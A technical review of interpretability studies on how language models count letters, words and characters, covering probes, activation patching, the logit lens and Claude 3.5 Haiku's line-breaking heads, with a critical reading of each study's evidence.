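| 1 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | No |

Such a model would pass most easily on words where "1" happens to be right. If its logits were fixed, its preference would be the same on both prompts, and no pair would meet the other condition. In the remaining pairs, the model favoured "1" somewhat more on one prompt than on the other. Patching then traces the causes of this difference, which could include the number of a's in "apple" and "ada", but also the words' lengths or how common they are.

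Datta and colleagues do not discuss this effect of the filter, or report how many pairs passed it and what the correct answers to those pairs were. Without those figures, weak restoration in many places could reflect either diffuse counting or a mixture of unrelated influences on the model's preference for "1".

### Do the last layers suppress the right answer?

The failure to find heads explains little about why the answers are wrong. For this, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, and measured a gap at successive points in the network:

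gap = probability of the model's final answer − probability of the right answer

They take growth in this gap as a sign that a component suppresses the right answer. In both models for which they give figures, most of it occurred at the very end:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 points | negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
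| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

Datta and colleagues call these components a "negative circuit" that overrides a correct count with a simpler strategy. They report the same pattern in larger and instruction-tuned models, and conclude that increasing scale or doing more of the usual training won't fix the problem.

However, the choice of prompts guarantees a gap. If a model answers "1" when the right answer is 2, "1" must have the higher probability at the final layer. In the early layers, the logit lens usually spreads probability over a large vocabulary, so neither digit has much and the gap is close to zero. The gap has to grow somewhere in between, and if it grows late, this may only mean that the model settles on an answer late.

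The gap can also grow while the right answer becomes more probable. Datta and colleagues write that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of the answer that fits the model's strategy by about 30%, whereas the figures in the table show the gap growing by 17 points in that layer. They don't explain the difference. If both figures are percentage points and refer to the same prompts, the right answer must have gained about 13 points. For example, with invented starting values:

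| Qwen, right answer 2 | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| After the last layer | 50% | 25% | 25 points |

Here the last layer raises the model's confidence in both digits, but more in the wrong one. For Llama, the figures are about 7% and 7.7 points, so the right answer would have lost less than a point. These calculations depend on what the 30% refers to, and it may be measured in some other way. Still, they show that we can't tell from the gap alone whether the layer suppresses one answer or promotes the other.

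Suppression would mean that the right answer is ahead in some layer and then falls behind. Datta and colleagues describe a gap that widens in later layers, which is a weaker result. The probes don't show that the right answer was ever ahead, because a probe can find a count in a format that the output layer doesn't use, so the right answer may never have competed with "1".

A simpler explanation for Qwen's behaviour starts from Datta and colleagues' suggestion that the model prefers "1" because a letter usually occurs once in a word in ordinary text. The last layers may then supply "1" as a default when no better candidate has reached the answer position. Testing the same components on prompts that the model gets right would help to decide between the two accounts. If they raise "1" by as much when the answer is 1, they are promoting a default regardless of the count. It would also help to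 test them on prompts that call for a small number but don't involve letters.

The most direct test would be to switch off the supposed negative components and see whether the model then counts correctly. If its answers only became more varied, or it stopped giving a number, the components would not have been suppressing a correct answer. Datta and colleagues report no such test, but they cite one patching result in support. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 4 of layer 32 had a consistently negative restoration score of 10% to 15%, meaning that inserting its output from the clean prompt shifted the model away from the clean prompt's answer.

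They describe this head as part of the final layer and connect it with the 9 points that the logit lens attributes to the attention heads there. But *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) numbers the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 35, which makes layer 32 the fourth from the end. Either the label is wrong or the head is outside the layer it is supposed to explain. If the head is outside that layer, its effect could still be real, and Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that also work against the right answer, but it would not support the claim about the final layer.

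### Number comparison in models of the same size

Bhardia and colleagues applied activation patching to some of the same models on a task that the models can do, which provides a useful check on the search for heads. They used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and checked whether "Yes" or "No" had the higher logit. All six of their models, which have 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, answered at least 98% of 1,000 random prompts correctly. For patching, they made the corrupted prompt by swapping the two numbers, so both prompts contained the same digits but had opposite answers.

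In Qwen2.5-3B, which answered 99.8% of the questions correctly, head 5 in layer 24 restored 37% of the difference and head 7 in the same layer restored 20%. The next-highest head restored 7%. The same two heads also restored the most with two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

Bhardia and colleagues examined what these heads add to the residual stream. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each head's outputs formed separate groups for "Yes" and "No" questions along the main direction. The vectors entering layer 24 were not clearly separated along the two main directions, but those entering layer 25 were. This suggests that the heads produce the signal instead of passing on an existing one, though it could have been present earlier in directions the analysis left out.

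They also moved each head's output along its main direction. The model's preference between "Yes" and "No" changed roughly in proportion, and its answer often flipped. They then patched the connections between heads and found that head 12 in layer 20 was the most important source of input to the two heads. Downstream, one of the two heads contributed most to a neuron that favours "Yes", and the other to a neuron that favours "No".

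The picture was less uniform across models. These are the restoration scores of the three strongest heads in each:

| Model | Accuracy | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 98.1% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
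| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 99.8% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models rely on a few heads, whereas Llama and Gemma use many. The scores support this for Gemma, but Llama's strongest head stands out from the rest more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The evidence for a diffuse mechanism in Llama is therefore mainly their other finding, that the two answers were already separable before the layer of its strongest head.

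Datta and colleagues found no heads in Qwen2.5-3B, but these results make it unlikely that this is simply because patching doesn't work on that model. Patching finds localised heads in it when the model has a reliable way of reaching the answer. But number comparison is also an easier target, because each digit has its own position in the Qwen models. The relevant information is therefore visible in the input, like the capital letters in most of the acronym prompts.

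However, weak and scattered restoration doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. Gemma compared numbers almost perfectly, even though its strongest head scored only 0.08. A more informative search would use a model that gets all three counts right on words matched for length and repeated letters. Pairs such as "letter" and "severe" would serve as the clean and corrupted prompts.

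## Counts that can be read inside a model but are not stated

Datta and colleagues could read letter counts from inside models whose answers were close to chance. Three other studies from 2026 looked for the cause of this kind of gap between internal counts and answers in an easier task, counting whole words in a passage or list. The task is easier because every item appears in the prompt as at least one token, so the model doesn't have to recall a spelling.

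Three studies reach different conclusions about counting failures. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that the count lies in a direction that the output layer doesn't read. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traces the error to an MLP near the end of the network that writes a wrong number. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) reports that seven models given the same lists fail in different ways.

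### A direction that the output layer does not read

Garcia mainly studied Qwen3-8B, giving it passages that mention an animal several times, with similar animals as distractors, and asking, for example, how many cats are in the passage. Garcia averaged the model's vectors at the counted words and trained a linear probe to predict the count from the average. The probe's R², the share of the variation in the count it explains, was 0.977 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.997. Yet when Garcia allowed only the digits 1 to 9 as answers, the model picked the right one 13.7% of the time, barely above the 11% expected from guessing.

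The output layer holds a row of weights for each token and compares the final vector with every row:

logit = length of the row × length of the final vector × cosine of the angle between them

Garcia measured the cosine between the probe's direction and the rows for number tokens, where 1 means that the two point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Ignoring sign, the cosine averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 at any layer. Garcia concludes that the model has the count but stores it where those rows can't pick it up.

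Two changes to the model improved its counting, though not under the same conditions:

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Weights trained | Accuracy when only digits are allowed | Accuracy in free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrain the output rows for the nine digits | 36,864 | 60.7% | 0% |
| Add a small trained update to the attention weights | 7.67 million | 96.0% | 83.1% |

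The new output rows failed in free generation because the model never wrote a digit within its eight-token limit. The 83.1% is an average over training runs that mixed item counting, character counting and addition. Models trained only on item counting scored between 94.5% and 97.0%.

### What a small cosine shows

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles. *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026) gives the rule: the dot product of two random directions in n dimensions has an average of zero and a variance of 1/n. Qwen3-8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions:

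typical cosine = √(1 ÷ 4,096) = 1 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.016

Garcia's average is therefore the expected default. Garcia makes the same comparison, with an average of 0.013 for random directions, and takes the match as confirmation that the output layer can't read the count. To answer the objection that all directions are nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions, Garcia points to features that the model expresses. A probe for the model's next token had a cosine of 0.115, and probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48.

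Those probes predict what the model is about to output, so some alignment is almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison is with counts that the model outputs correctly. In Garcia's paper, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 88.7% of the time on more natural passages, but the cosine was only 0.015. If the angle is the same when the model succeeds, it can't be what makes the model fail. In another experiment, retraining the digit rows on counting data brought accuracy to 51.5%, while the cosine rose from 0.007 to 0.028, still below the 0.032 that Garcia takes as a sign of misalignment.

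We can learn little from the angle, partly because most of the network lies between the probe and the output. Garcia's best probes for Qwen3-8B read layers 2 and 3 of 36, and later layers can rewrite the count in a different direction. Garcia also checked layers 31 to 35, using four methods to find the count direction. Two gave cosines close to the random baseline, and the other two gave 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the baseline.

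The main probe reads an average over the counted words, while the output layer reads only the last token. No single position in the model holds that average. This difference matters less because Garcia repeated the measurement at the last token and could read the count there from layer 2 onwards, with an R² of at least 0.99 and cosines of at most 0.014.

The result at layer 0 is harder to interpret. A single round of attention might produce a signal that grows with the number of similar words without anything one would call counting. A high R² can also hide sizeable errors. Garcia's main dataset uses the counts 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 equally often, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.8:

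typical error at layer 0 = 3.8 × √(1 − 0.977) ≈ 0.6
typical error at the best layer = 3.8 × √(1 − 0.997) ≈ 0.2

An error of 0.6 is too large to identify the right whole number reliably, but 0.2 is usually small enough. So the model forms a usable estimate within a few layers, although the probe's success at layer 0 does not show that the model has counted by that layer.

### What the repairs show

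Retraining the nine output rows is much like training another probe. Each row is a set of linear weights on the final vector, so if that vector contains the count in linear form, training can find new rows that read it, regardless of the old rows' angle. The 60.7% result confirms that some information about the count reaches the end of the network, but it doesn't show that the old rows' angle caused the failure.

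The digits-only test also forces an answer when the model isn't about to give one. In all 600 of Garcia's baseline prompts, some other token scored higher than any digit. When it could generate freely, the model often started with a phrase such as "Let's see". Its accuracy in free generation without any repair ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt format and the number of tokens allowed. In chat format, when the model could reason first, accuracy reached 91%. Much of the failure may therefore come from demanding the number immediately.

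The attention update is more useful in practice because it works in free generation. Garcia argues that it corrects how attention routes the count to the output. But in a test with one random seed, training only the MLPs gave 96.0%, while training the attention weights that Garcia recommends gave 63.5%. Hundreds of counting examples may teach the model to answer promptly with a number, and changes in many parts of the network could achieve that.

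In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested whether a model uses the direction that a probe finds, which neither repair does. They had six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters count identical items in a sequence. A linear probe could read the count from the vector at the last token, but moving the vector along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. When they replaced the whole final-layer vector with one from a prompt with a different count, the model gave the first token of the other prompt's answer, even if they reset the part of the vector that the probe reads.

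These edits support Garcia's view that a readable count direction may have no effect on the answer. However, Dai and Fan fitted the direction on sequences short enough for the models to count correctly, so the models evidently produce the right answers in some other way. On longer sequences, where the models failed, the probes no longer recovered the exact count at any layer, so part of the failure there was in the count itself.

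Models that count objects in images behaved differently. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) added a vector that pointed from the model's own answer towards the true count, as defined by a probe. This raised accuracy on four sets of synthetic images, while random directions lowered it, so the later layers of those models must respond to the probe's direction to some extent. However, the added vectors were sometimes very large. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the largest would have been about as long as the vector it was added to.

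### A late MLP that writes a number

Venkatesh asked five instruction-tuned models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Each "apple" was one token. These are the answers for lists with different separators, and for a list of ten different words:

| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Ten different words, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 11 |
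| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The logit lens suggests that in each of the three models that fail, an MLP 85% to 93% of the way through the model writes the wrong number. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B, where the MLP in layer 26 changes the highest-ranked number from "10" to "14". When Venkatesh separated the apples with commas, new lines or vertical bars, the same MLP promoted the right answer and the model gave it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's main results show that commas fix the answer, but a later passage says that no separator does.

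In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP in layer 14 changes the highest-ranked number from "12" to "8", and both are wrong. Even in the 3B model, the highest-ranked number just before the MLP was "10" for lists of ten, eleven and twelve apples, which looks more like a default than a count.

To test whether the MLPs cause the errors, Venkatesh set their output to zero. In the 3B model he also tried replacing it with its average over lists of different words. The answers changed as follows:

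| Number of apples | 1B, intact | 1B, MLP set to zero | 3B, MLP set to zero | 3B, MLP replaced with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

None of the interventions restored "10" for ten apples. In the 1B model, removing the MLP never fixed a wrong answer and made the one right answer wrong. The 3B model did better with the average, which gave the right answer for eight, nine and eleven apples. However, the average may favour "11", because the model gives that answer for the list of different words. Both interventions in the 3B model raised the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one at every length. The MLP in layer 26 therefore contributes to the error, but removing it doesn't reveal a correct count that the model would otherwise have stated.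 This is still a more direct test than Datta and colleagues made of their claim about late suppression in letter counting.

The evidence that these models have the right count comes from linear probes with an R² above 0.99 in much of the network. Venkatesh trained them on 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. The prompts differed only in the number of apples, so a higher count always meant a longer prompt. A probe could do well by reading the last token's distance from the start, which GPT-2 small also seems to track when it completes acronyms. Garcia's passages are better in this respect because their length varied independently of the count.

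### Different errors on identical prompts

Both Garcia and Venkatesh report the same pattern in several models and suggest a common cause. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this more directly by giving seven instruction-tuned models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt asked for the number of items in a bracketed list of 3 to 15 common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. Here are four of the models, with their accuracy on common English words:

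| Model | Accuracy | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | A nearby even number when the length is odd |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | A nearby even number when the length is odd |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | One of a few mid-sized numbers, usually too low |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | Too low in 99% of its errors |

Qwen2.5-32B was right for all lists of ten common words, 5% of the lists of eleven and 75% of the lists of twelve. The patterns don't simply follow the model family, since the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 has no preference for even numbers. All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens, so the errors were not due to longer token sequences.

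When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its last layer still gave the right count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. After training on lists of up to ten items, the probe predicted about ten for every longer list and never gave the right count, so it can't have found a general scale for numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the vectors hold a count of limited range and resolution, and say that the output layer may not use the same direction as the probe.

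Multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5 corrected some of the counting errors. The layer was selected on half of the failures and tested on the other half, to avoid choosing one that happened to work best on a few examples. The change fixed 20% of the failures on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, where an earlier test on eight failures had suggested about 69%. In Qwen2.5-32B it also made 182 correct answers wrong while fixing 84, so it shifted which answers the model favored more than it repaired the counting.

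When asked to list the items before giving the number, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B did far better, getting between 97% and 100% right. Listing may work because each item gets its own place in the list, but it may not help when the items are identical. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in how far they could count identical items was zero.

Post-training seems to strengthen the errors but may not create them. On longer lists of common words, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate for even lengths than for odd ones. Instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for a cause in OLMo 2's training data, but the frequency of numbers in the text did not explain which wrong answers the model preferred on longer lists.

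Preferred numbers also occur outside text. *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark for video models that count repeated actions, found that a linear probe was more accurate than the model's answer, although the probe and the output layer read the same vector. When *RepProbe* restricted the answers to number words, one model settled on "fifteen" and another on "eighteen".

### Results that separate the explanations

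If the output layer can't decode the direction that represents the count, the logit lens should not rank the right number highest at any depth. If a late MLP overwrites the count, the right number should rank highest before that MLP and drop after it, and removing the MLP should restore its rank.

In Garcia's test of Qwen3-8B, the lens ranked the right number first among numbers for 41.6% of prompts at layer 26 and for 38.6% at the end. Some information about the count therefore reaches a format that the output layer can read. The last layers lose little of it, so there can be little late overwriting in that model.

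Ait Hou and colleagues saw much more change in the late layers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 27B. They took lists of 11, 13 and 15 items that the models had miscounted, supplied the first digit, "1", and used the lens to follow the second. The right digit was ahead of the wrong one in the middle of the network but fell behind later, as one would expect from overwriting. The change to the MLPs helped Qwen somewhat but did almost nothing for Gemma, so the late reversal may come from different components in the two models.

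Both explanations also leave some errors unexplained. A direction that no digit row reads doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B can count ten and twelve items but not eleven. A late MLP could add a preference for even numbers, but Venkatesh's fixed "8" and "14" are a different kind of error. Ait Hou and colleagues don't propose a single mechanism, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a cause or repair found in one model applies to another.

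### Counting characters

Of the three, only Garcia also tests character counting. When its output was restricted to digits, Qwen3-8B got 49.3% right, while a probe got 96.8%. Retraining the nine output rows raised the model's accuracy to 98.0%. But in free generation, the model reached only 51.2% after an attention update trained on character counting, compared with 86.5% for item counting in the same experiment.

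Garcia's 98.0% may not mean that character counting has the simpler problem, in which the model already has the count and needs only a better output layer to report it. Garcia reports no word-only baseline, and the best probe for letter counts was right only about 66% of the time once Acharya and colleagues had removed most shortcuts. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether an accurate letter count is usually present.

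Letter counting can also fail in ways that counting apples cannot. Before it produces an answer, a model may have the wrong letters for a token or fail to combine the letters of several tokens. Even a full explanation of why Llama-3.2-3B answers "14" when given ten apples would not cover those earlier steps.

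## Tracking line length in characters

Language models are much better at counting characters when they only need to know how long each token is. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where the lines break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

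Researchers removed the line breaks from prose passages and rewrapped the text, fitting as many whole words on each line as a fixed limit allowed. The limits ranged from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model usually broke the lines in the right places, whatever the limit. It had to infer both the limit and its position in the line from tokens alone.

### One line with numbers

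The main example has a limit of 50 characters, and its last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The obvious next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop:

| Quantity | Characters |
|---|---|
| Line limit | 50 |
| Written so far | 42 |
| Left on the line | 50 − 42 = 8 |
| Needed for a space, "aluminum" and a full stop | 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 |

Ten characters don't fit into eight, so the model should start a new line. In a second version of the prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the word is "tin", which needs only five characters and fits.

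The earlier lines show the limit only approximately. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have taken it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the evidence from several lines into one width.

### Adding up token lengths

To break lines, the model first needs the length of each token, which it has learned to store in the token embedding. When the researchers averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, the averages for 1 to 14 characters formed a roughly circular pattern. Sato and Sasano had to correct for length when they probed embeddings for letters, because their probes could use it as a shortcut.

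Attention heads then add up the lengths. It isn't obvious how they can do this, because a head's output is a weighted average, and the average length of the tokens doesn't reveal how many there are. The newline at the start of the line solves the problem. In a simplified version that Gurnee and colleagues describe, every token since the newline gets the same fixed share of attention, and the newline gets whatever is left. Each token contributes an amount proportional to its length, while the newline contributes nothing. Suppose the share is 0.1 and each word in the example is one token, including any space before it and the comma after "13":

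output = 0.1 × (7 + 5 + 7 + 7 + 4 + 5 + 7) = 0.1 × 42 = 4.2

The newline gets the remaining 0.3 of the attention. Since a token's share doesn't shrink as the line grows, the output rises with every character. This works for up to ten tokens, which together use all the attention. Longer lines require a smaller share per token or more heads.

The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use a rougher method. Five heads in layer 0, the first layer, matter most. Each attends only to the newline for some number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Head 1 attends to the newline for about four tokens, while its output favours counts between 5 and 20. About eight tokens into the line, it no longer attends to the newline and its default estimate is 40 characters, which it lowers if the recent tokens are short and raises if they are long. The other heads switch at different points, so together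 the five cover the whole line.

Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so the token count alone would give an estimate of about 32 characters for the seven words in the example. The correction for long tokens has to add the other ten.

The summed output of the five heads predicts the true count with an R² of 0.93. With 11 heads from the first two layers, R² rises to 0.97. The heads in layer 1 make a similar calculation but can also use the estimate from layer 0, which makes the count more precise. Gurnee and colleagues left MLPs out of this part of the analysis because the attention heads had about four times as much effect on the count.

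### Why the count lies on a curve

To see how the model represents the count, the researchers averaged its vectors after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 points form a curve that winds through space somewhat like a spring, whereas they would lie along a straight line if the model stored the count as a single quantity. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between them. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold: a point on it can only move forwards or backwards, even though the curve bends through a larger space.

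Storing the 150 counts along a curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very long vectors or a large number of dimensions. On a straight line, either the vectors for high counts would be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid both problems but take up 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between the two.

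A linear probe can predict the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985 even though the model doesn't store the count along a line, which is another reason for caution about the probes in studies of counting words. The count is also less exact than that R² suggests. Probes that chose among the 150 possible counts had a typical error of about 5 characters after layer 1, which is larger than the two-character difference that decides the "aluminum" example. Later layers represent the count more precisely.

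The researchers first noticed the count through features, the interpretable units that Ameisen and colleagues also used to trace acronyms. Each of ten features responds to a range of positions in the line, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen further along the line. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between them. Separately trained feature sets of different sizes divided the line in much the same way, so the ranges are probably not an accident of one training run.

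### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the newline tokens, where separate features respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. A few "boundary heads" then compare this width with the current line's character count.

How strongly an attention head attends to an earlier position depends on how well that position's vector matches the current one after the head transforms both. Before this transformation, the vectors for the count and the line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head transforms them, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly smaller than the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

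The curve makes this comparison possible because the head can rotate one curve until, for example, a count of 42 lines up with a width of 50. If the model stored both quantities along straight lines, comparing them would amount to multiplying them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 leave 8 characters, and a count of 30 and a width of 70 leave 40, but both pairs multiply to 2,100.

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely. One head, for example, produces similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain. Two other heads in the same layer line up the curves at different distances, and the sum of the three outputs distinguishes distances across the whole range. The model has similar groups of about three heads in several layers.

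### Deciding whether the next word fits

The model also needs the length of the next word before writing it. Gurnee and colleagues traced the "aluminum" prompt with an attribution graph and found that the most influential feature responds when the next word would exceed the limit. Its two strongest inputs were a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for the approaching end of the line. This feature makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features do the opposite when the next word only just fits.

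About 90% of the way through the network, the vectors for remaining space and next-token length vary in nearly perpendicular directions. This makes the decision simple, because a flat boundary can separate the combinations that fit from those that don't:

excess = length of the next word − characters left = 10 − 8 = 2

A positive excess means a new line is needed. On real text, a boundary based on the average vectors had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it scored a true line break higher than a position without one 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the boundary uses only three dimensions, and others because the model predicts a different word from the one that follows. Gurnee and colleagues add that multi-token words must require another mechanism, which they did not find.

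### Interventions on the count

To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers removed the dimensions that contain it from the vectors in one early layer. This made predictions much worse when the next token was a newline but had little effect elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions and compared the damage.

They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt without changing the text:

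patched vector = original vector − average vector for 42 + average vector for the new count

If the account is right, a low enough count should make the model write "aluminum", because the word would then fit. The patch changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough. A similar patch to the number of characters left also changed the model's preference for a newline. However, Gurnee and colleagues made both patches in a single prompt.

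### Character sequences that mislead the heads

The researchers also looked at the counting heads in other text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. Git, a program for tracking changes to files, uses "@@" as a separator in its lists of changes, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the newline.

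This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted "@@" in the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths, the heads attended to it as well as to the earlier newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

They then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline from 0.79, but a newline usually remained the most likely next token. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these looked like code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the newline's probability more.

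Inserting "@@" could also change the model's answer when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, regardless of the order of the options. But if the part after "@@" was longer than the other option, the model correctly chose the other option. It seems to have measured the text from "@@" onwards.

The success of "@@" is good evidence for the account because the researchers predicted it from the behaviour of the heads. The results for the other sequences are less clear because a string such as "}}" might both distract the heads and make the passage look like code, where line breaks follow different rules. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving the inserted string in place could separate these effects.

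### A distributed count with specialised heads

How well this mechanism meets the four tests for a dedicated circuit depends on whether one considers the heads or the vectors they produce. Eleven heads compute most of the character count, and a few others compare it with the line width. These heads are few enough to study individually, but the full mechanism also includes heads that measure the width and large families of features near the output.

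The model needs the dimensions that contain the count, because removing them damages line breaking far more than removing random ones. This does not show that it needs each of the heads, since others might take over if one were missing. The mechanism is also fairly consistent, except for the effects of "@@" and similar strings. The boundary heads work for many widths, and Gurnee and colleagues say that the same method extends to other separators, such as double newlines.

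Removing the character count hardly affects predictions other than newlines, so its dimensions are quite specific to line breaking. The heads that measure line width can be less specialised. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of them across a broad range of text and found that it does at least two other jobs. When the tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same for long words split into several tokens, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's internal vectors for the three behaviours form separate clusters, so the behaviours are probably distinct rather than forms of one general behaviour.

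The count is therefore distributed over several heads, each with an identifiable role in producing it. Luger and colleagues similarly say that each line-breaking head is interpretable on its own, even though together they do something complex. The search for heads in letter counting scored one head at a time, so it could have missed such an arrangement.

The researchers first used only probes and patching and made little progress. Some of their probes looked for a mixture of position and line width, which the model does not represent cleanly, and they did not expect it to store the width only at newlines. They learned which quantities to look for from the features and the attribution graph. A search for a letter-counting circuit could likewise fail because it looked for the wrong quantity, but that would not explain why the models studied so far count letters so badly.

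### Length instead of letters

This mechanism uses only the length of each token, so it treats "aluminum" and "sandwich" the same because both have eight letters. It would not help a model count the m's in "aluminum". Letter counting requires separate information about how many times each letter of the alphabet appears in each token.

Tracking line length is also much more useful than counting letters for predicting ordinary text. In fixed-width text, every line break is a token to predict, and a model that tracks its position in the line will predict these tokens better. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which line breaking was among the 400 main clusters of skills in a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. Character lengths are also useful after a break. If a line ends six characters early, the next word was probably too long to fit in that space, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has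 features that track the unused space. By contrast, predicting text rarely depends on how many times a letter occurs in a word.

The count is a side effect of training in the sense used here, but training frequently rewards the right count, which may explain why the mechanism is much clearer than anything found for letter counting. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they found such clear structure because the model does the task so well, and they recommend studying behaviours that are common in training text. Their example is therefore favourable by design and may not be typical of how models handle characters.

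### Line breaking in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the interventions on the same model. They can look for similar behaviour in open ones. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. It also trained linear probes to read the number of characters since the last newline:

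| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best R² of the probe | Layer with the best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75%, depending on size | 0.491 | 18 |

(The ranges cover several models in the family, while the probe results are for one model.)

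Size alone does not explain these differences. Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2 model, which has more parameters. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more, but it did not test this by changing the data. The suggestion would fit the idea that models learn to count characters from text with fixed line widths.

The probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model breaks lines. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², yet the larger one predicts many more breaks correctly. The smaller model may represent its position without being able to compare it with the line width. Gemma 3 breaks lines well but has a low R², possibly because it represents the count on a curve that a linear probe fits poorly.

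In the models with strong probe results, the average vectors for successive positions also formed smooth curves, often shaped like a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) likewise reports a helix-like curve in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer where T-Tech could read the position best in that model. However, the T-Tech documents all had a line limit of 150 characters. The number of characters written therefore determined the number left, and a probe for one could just as well have been reading the other.

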